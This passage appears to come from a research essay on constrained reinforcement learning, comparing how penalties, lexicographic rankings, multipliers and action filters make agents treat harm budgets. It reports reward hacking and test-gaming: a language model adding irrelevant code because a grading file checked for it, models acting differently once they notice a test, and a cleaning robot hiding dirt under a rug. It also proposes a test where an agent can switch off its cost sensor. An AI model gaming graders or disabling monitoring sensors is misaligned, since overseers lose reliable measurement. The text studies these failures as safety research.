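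The most direct evidence comes from raising the budget. Cost or resource use generally rose with the budget in both Moghimi and Ávila Pires's policies and Lamb and colleagues' language-model agents, which counts against a fixed aversion to cost. But both groups trained their agents on many budgets, which penalises a fixed aversion, so an agent trained on one budget may behave differently.

An idle option removes the reward altogether, as when the parcels run out and the robot waits among fragile stock. An averse robot would move away from the stock, and an entitled one would bump into more of it when it had more budget left. Two earlier results come close to this test. In the driving task, raising only the allowance for touching vases barely changed contact, and Han's models left most of their allowance for refusing harmless requests unused. Both results are evidence against entitlement.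 They provide little evidence about aversion, because the driving agent was still restricted from moving vases, and Han's models lost reward when they refused harmless requests.

The remaining test gives the agent a switch that turns off its cost sensor without preventing any damage. An agent whose goal is a low reading will use it, while one whose goal is to keep the vases intact won't. The test only works if the budget is slack, because under a binding budget an agent with no aversion at all could also use the switch to make room for more reward. The agent must also understand what the switch does, which limits the test to fairly capable systems. Some language models do act on knowledge of how they are measured. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, a model found a grading file in its workspace and added an irrelevant piece of code because the file checked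 for it.

Their method of training on contrasting documents could also be adapted to budgets, since they propose it for studying other dispositions. One copy of a model would learn that its grader deducts points for all harm, and the other that the grader deducts points only above a limit. If the first copy became more cautious than the second, the caution would depend on the expected grade. If both stayed equally cautious below the limit, the cause could be an aversion or a habit. The experimenter could distinguish these by testing a kind of harm absent from training, since a general aversion to harm should carry over to it but a habit tied to familiar cues should not.

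Stating the grading rule in the prompt would be simpler but less reliable. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise such a statement as a sign of a test and choose what they think the evaluator wants. A model given a harm budget might therefore look restrained only because it had noticed it was being tested.

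## Which training designs keep a limit a limit?

A training design keeps a cost limit as a side condition if it gives the agent a reason to reduce cost only when the agent would otherwise exceed the limit. Penalties that apply only to cost above the budget come close, as do filters that remove actions that would exceed the budget. Neither discourages gratuitous cost, which is cost within the budget that earns no reward. A tie-breaking rule does, but it gives cost a small weight of its own.

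The table shows what the delivery robot does under five designs. On each trip, it can take the slow route (reward 6, cost 0), the fast route (reward 10, cost 4) or the third route (reward 10, cost 4.8).

| Design | When cost matters | With a budget of 5 | With a budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess-only penalty | Only above the limit | Fast or third, no preference | Always slow, if the penalty is heavy enough |
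| Cost as a tie-breaker | At the limit, and between policies with equal reward | Always fast | Fast on one trip in four |
| Threshold rule | Only above the limit, where it outranks reward | Fast or third, no preference | Always slow |
| Multiplier updated in deployment | Whenever the multiplier is above zero | Fast or third, no preference | Fast on about one trip in four |
| Action filter | Only when the budget can't cover an action | Fast or third, no preference | Always slow |

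The excess-only penalty and the action filter apply the limit to each trip, and the threshold rule compares only policies that always take the same route, so all three rule out the fast route under a budget of 1.

### Penalising only the excess

An excess-only constraint counts max(0, C − d), where C is the cost of an episode, so the agent has no reason to over-comply.

The penalty has to be heavy enough to deter fast trips. Under a budget of 1, a fast trip exceeds the limit by 3, so it scores 10 − 3w, where w is the weight on the excess. A slow trip scores 6, so the robot respects the limit only if w is above 4/3. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* shows that, in general, the average excess of an optimal policy is at most the reward lost by complying in every episode, divided by w. For the robot, that bound is 4/w.

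The paper's main version is harsher because once an episode crosses the limit, it penalises all the accumulated cost, not just the excess. With a limit of 25 and a weight of 1, an episode with a cost of 25 has no penalty and one with a cost of 26 has a penalty of 26. An agent that can't predict its costs exactly might stay well below the limit to avoid this jump, much as Gate-Neg may have made language-model agents hesitate. To counter this, the paper's algorithm cuts the weight by 5 per cent, down to a set minimum, whenever the highest cost in recent episodes is within the limit.

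When the multiplier changes during training, the ordinary update can raise it but never lower it, because excess can't be negative. Moghimi and Ávila Pires subtract a small tolerance from the measured excess, which lets the multiplier fall when the agent complies.

Even so, an agent may use much less than its budget. On the driving task Goal, Moghimi and Ávila Pires's flexible agent, trained on random budgets, used less than half of its budget of 25. A version trained only for that budget had a mean cost of 2.9. It exceeded the limit in fewer than 1 per cent of episodes but earned about a tenth less reward than the flexible agent. There was no penalty on cost within the budget, so that can't explain the caution. Moghimi and Ávila Pires believe that training on random budgets helped the flexible agent by making it explore more.

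### Cost as a tie-breaker

A lexicographic rule ranks objectives by priority, so the second objective matters only in choosing between policies that tie on the first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that maximise one reward, then maximise a second among the policies that are best on the first, and so on.

A designer could rank compliance with the budget first, reward second and low cost third. With a budget of 5, the fast and third routes tie on reward, and the robot takes the fast one because it costs 0.8 less. When the budget is binding, the low-cost objective changes nothing, because optimal policies already avoid any cost that doesn't increase reward.

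This robot has a reason to reduce cost within its budget. If the parcels ran out, it would move away from fragile stock, as a robot averse to cost would. But it would never give up a parcel to avoid a bump that its budget allows.

An agent's estimates of reward contain errors, so exact ties are rare in practice. Skalse and colleagues' algorithms therefore treat values within a set tolerance as equal, which gives cost somewhat more influence. Suppose the tolerance is 0.2 and the robot can drive the fast route carefully, for a reward of 9.8 at a cost of 3. It will, giving up 0.2 of reward to save 1 unit of cost. It would give up just as much reward to save a thousandth of a unit, because the size of the saving doesn't matter when the loss is within the tolerance.

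If the tolerance applies to every decision, the losses can add up. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total loss on the top-ranked reward is eventually at most τ/(1 − γ), where τ is the tolerance and γ is the discount factor. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the total loss can be up to 1.

### Ranking cost above reward

In their own safety experiments, Skalse and colleagues used the opposite order, ranking low cost above reward. *LexiSafe* (2026), a method that learns from recorded data, also ranks safety above performance. With this ranking, the delivery robot always takes the slow route, whatever its budget, because the designer made minimising cost an end in itself.

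*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that has to reach a target near an unsafe region. Under a penalty, or a limit that allows some risk, the best path cuts through the region to arrive sooner. If safety comes first, or the limit is zero, the best path stays out of the region.

Skalse and colleagues argue that this order is useful when a designer wants a policy to be as safe as possible but doesn't know how safe it can be. Their results show that it can reduce reward. In a pole-balancing task with a cost for leaving a safe area, two of their three algorithms cut cost more aggressively than the other methods and earned less reward. In a grid-navigation task, the third algorithm was the safest but earned no reward. The other two earned more reward than the conventional constrained methods and were about as safe as most of them.

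A large enough multiplier has the same effect as ranking cost first. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculates how high a cap on the multiplier must be for any reduction in expected cost to outweigh any gain in reward. For example, the cap must be above about 27,000 if the maximum reward is 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, the smallest difference between two costs is 1 and the rarest relevant event has a probability of 1 per cent.

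### Threshold rules and their critics

The method in *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) ranks constraints above reward but ignores further reductions in cost once a policy meets them. Under a limit of 25, policies with 3 and 24 bumps tie on cost, so the one with the higher reward ranks first. If both exceed the limit, the one with the lower cost ranks first, regardless of reward.

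The rule therefore acts as a side condition while the agent is within budget, but makes the agent minimise cost whenever it is over. If building work pushed every route over the budget, the robot would immediately switch to the one with the lowest cost, even if that route earned no reward. An ordinary multiplier has the same effect, but only after it has had time to grow. The paper describes its approach as conservative because it checks the limit from every possible starting state, not just on average.

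In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert prefer a flexible trade-off to a threshold. Their function gives diminishing credit for gains and exponentially growing penalties for losses. In a toy problem called BreakableBottles, an agent that used this kind of trade-off learned the solution faster than one that first met a safety threshold and then maximised performance.

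Learning speed on a toy problem is weak evidence of whether an agent treats a limit as a side condition. A flexible trade-off does worse than a threshold at keeping the limit a side condition, because cost never stops mattering. It may still suit harms that have no natural level at which they stop mattering, such as broken vases.

Smith and colleagues also raise two difficulties that affect methods with several objectives in general. The first is calibration, since designers have to put the objectives on comparable scales. A strict ranking avoids setting an exchange rate between bumps and parcels, but it still needs a threshold for each kind of harm. The second is paralysis, because an agent with many cautious objectives may find no acceptable action. They suggest that this could sometimes be a good time to ask a person.

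### Updating the multiplier in deployment

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose a method called state augmentation, which updates the multiplier λ after training. During training, the algorithm draws values of λ at random and gives them to the policy as an input. The policy learns to maximise reward minus λ times cost for each value, so a single network contains a response to every value of λ.

In deployment, λ starts at zero, and the controlling program applies the ordinary update to it at a fixed interval of steps for as long as the agent runs.

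With a budget of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the two-route robot follows the same pattern as in the earlier training example. It makes four fast trips, then repeats a cycle of three slow trips and one fast one. This mixture comes from the changes in λ, and no fixed λ would reliably produce it.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average meets the requirements with probability one if some policy meets them with some margin, the rewards and costs are bounded, and the measurements are unbiased. Expected reward is then within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the step size and B is the largest possible gap between a round's cost and the budget. For the robot, B is 3, so its average reward must be within 0.45 of the best possible value, 7.

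They also tested the method on an agent that had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs met every requirement. The agent generally spent well over the required time in each region, but it had no other reward to pursue, so this doesn't show that it would give up reward to exceed a requirement.

An operator can change the budget without retraining, because only the update rule uses it. The robot never makes up the excess of about 10 units from its first trips, but after 1,000 trips this adds only 0.01 to its average cost. The guarantee doesn't apply to individual shifts, and each of the first four trips has a cost of four times the budget. The method also relies on a working cost sensor. If the sensor stopped registering bumps, λ would fall to zero and the robot would always take the fast route or the third one.

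### Removing actions the budget can't cover

Moghimi and Ávila Pires, like Lamb and colleagues, give their policies the remaining budget as an input, but the policies learn what to do when it runs low from penalties or lost rewards. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) separates cost from the training reward altogether. Its method first ignores reward and learns the lowest expected future cost achievable after each action. It then removes every action whose lowest expected cost exceeds the remaining budget, and trains the policy on reward alone using the actions that are left.

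Suppose the robot makes three trips with a total budget of 10 units. Cost plays no part in its choices for the first two trips, and it takes the fast route both times. That leaves 2 units, so the filter removes the fast route and the robot takes the slow one on the third trip.

Keeping track of the budget is harder when outcomes are random. Suppose the robot has 5 units left and is about to enter a lift that is equally likely to open onto an empty corridor, where it can avoid all cost, or a crowded one, where it will incur a cost of at least 6. The lowest expected cost is 3, so the filter allows the robot to enter. But if the doors open onto the crowded corridor, the robot will exceed its budget whatever it does.

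Brahmanage and Kumar solve this by carrying forward the spare budget, 5 − 3 = 2, and adding it to the lowest cost achievable from wherever the robot ends up. The new budget is 2 in the empty corridor and 8 in the crowded one, which still averages 5. They prove that every policy restricted this way keeps its expected cost within the original limit, as long as some policy can meet that limit.

The filter can be stricter than the stated limit. Under a cap of 1 on average cost, the two-route robot could earn 7, but with the filter it earns only 6. In Brahmanage and Kumar's grid-world test, the method's reward was slightly below the optimum when movements were noisy, and the gap closed as the noise decreased.

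They also trained policies from recorded data on 38 benchmark tasks in three groups. The policies used an average of 57, 67 and 81 per cent of the allowed cost in the respective groups. Errors in the learned cost estimates may account for some of the unused budget, so the filter's strictness is not the only possible explanation.

On HalfCheetah, the policies used 62 per cent of the allowed cost and reached a normalised reward of 0.93. The constrained decision transformer reached 1.00 using about 1 per cent. Most of the policies' cost was therefore unnecessary, and the filter did nothing to discourage it.

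The benchmark version doesn't block actions when the policy runs. Its training data pair each action only with budgets large enough for it, so the policy tends to learn behaviour that stays within budget. On one button-pressing task, the average cost was 79 per cent of the limit, but the results varied so widely that some must have been far above the limit.

### Prohibitions

A designer can also forbid an action instead of giving it a budget. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studied a simulated cleaning robot whose reward came from a sensor that can't distinguish a clean floor from one with dirt under a rug. Trained on this reward alone, the robot covered dirt and delivered none to the bin. Osei then added a fixed penalty for covering dirt and for ending an episode with undelivered dirt. The robot stopped covering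 dirt and delivered two of the four pieces, but it was still carrying a third when time ran out.

In this environment, the gain in the sensor reward always equals the number of pieces delivered plus the number of penalised events. A hard limit of K events per episode would therefore guarantee that deliveries are at most K below that gain. Osei suggests enforcing such a limit by blocking actions or ending the episode, but didn't train an agent that way. The guarantee also doesn't ensure useful work, because a robot that does nothing satisfies it.

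Blocking works well for covering dirt because that is a single action. It works less well for undelivered dirt, which results from not finishing a job, because the designer would have to block any pick-up that came too late for a delivery.

A block and a budget of zero rule out the same behaviour, but they affect training differently. With a budget of zero, the ordinary update can never lower λ, because cost can't be negative. Every accidental bump therefore increases the penalty for the rest of training. With a block, the agent never performs the action and is never penalised for it, so it can't learn an aversion to the action. It also doesn't learn restraint, and might perform the action if someone removed the block.

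Anthropic's hard constraints for Claude also limit Claude's own actions without giving it a goal to promote. They are harder to enforce by blocking actions than a rule against covering dirt, because a language model writes word by word and each word of a dangerous answer may be harmless on its own. If developers have to train the prohibition into the model instead, the model could still come to treat it as a goal.

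### How tight should the budget be?

None of these designs can correct a badly chosen budget. The agent can cause avoidable harm without violating the constraint if the budget is too loose, and training may push it to minimise cost at the expense of its task if the budget is too tight.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the right cost limit is often hard to choose by intuition alone. In some earlier experiments, researchers first had to train an agent without constraints to see what costs were typical. Roy and colleagues instead assign a cost of 1 to each step with an unwanted behaviour and 0 to every other step. The limit then becomes a share of steps, such as no more than 1 per cent in lava. This makes the limit easier to understand, but the designer still has to decide whether 1 per cent is acceptable.

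They also found that when an agent takes a long time to learn to satisfy a constraint, the multiplier can grow large enough to destabilise training. They therefore scale the weights on reward and cost to add up to one, much as Stooke and colleagues do. But this leaves little weight on the main task while the agent searches for a policy that complies, so they make success at the task a constraint too. The delivery robot, for example, would have to deliver a minimum number of parcels as well as stay within a maximum number of bumps.

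In Moghimi and Ávila Pires's harder driving task, which has three separate budgets, setting all three to zero was too tight. The agent earned about zero reward and still had a total cost of 4.3. With all three at 15, it earned 14.2 at a cost of 12.5, and at 25 it earned 16.4 at a cost of 27.9.

The first increase therefore added about 1.8 points of return per extra unit of cost, and the second only about 0.14. Because these policies take their budgets as inputs, a designer can measure such rates with a single trained policy and stop raising the budget when another unit of cost does more harm than the extra return is worth.
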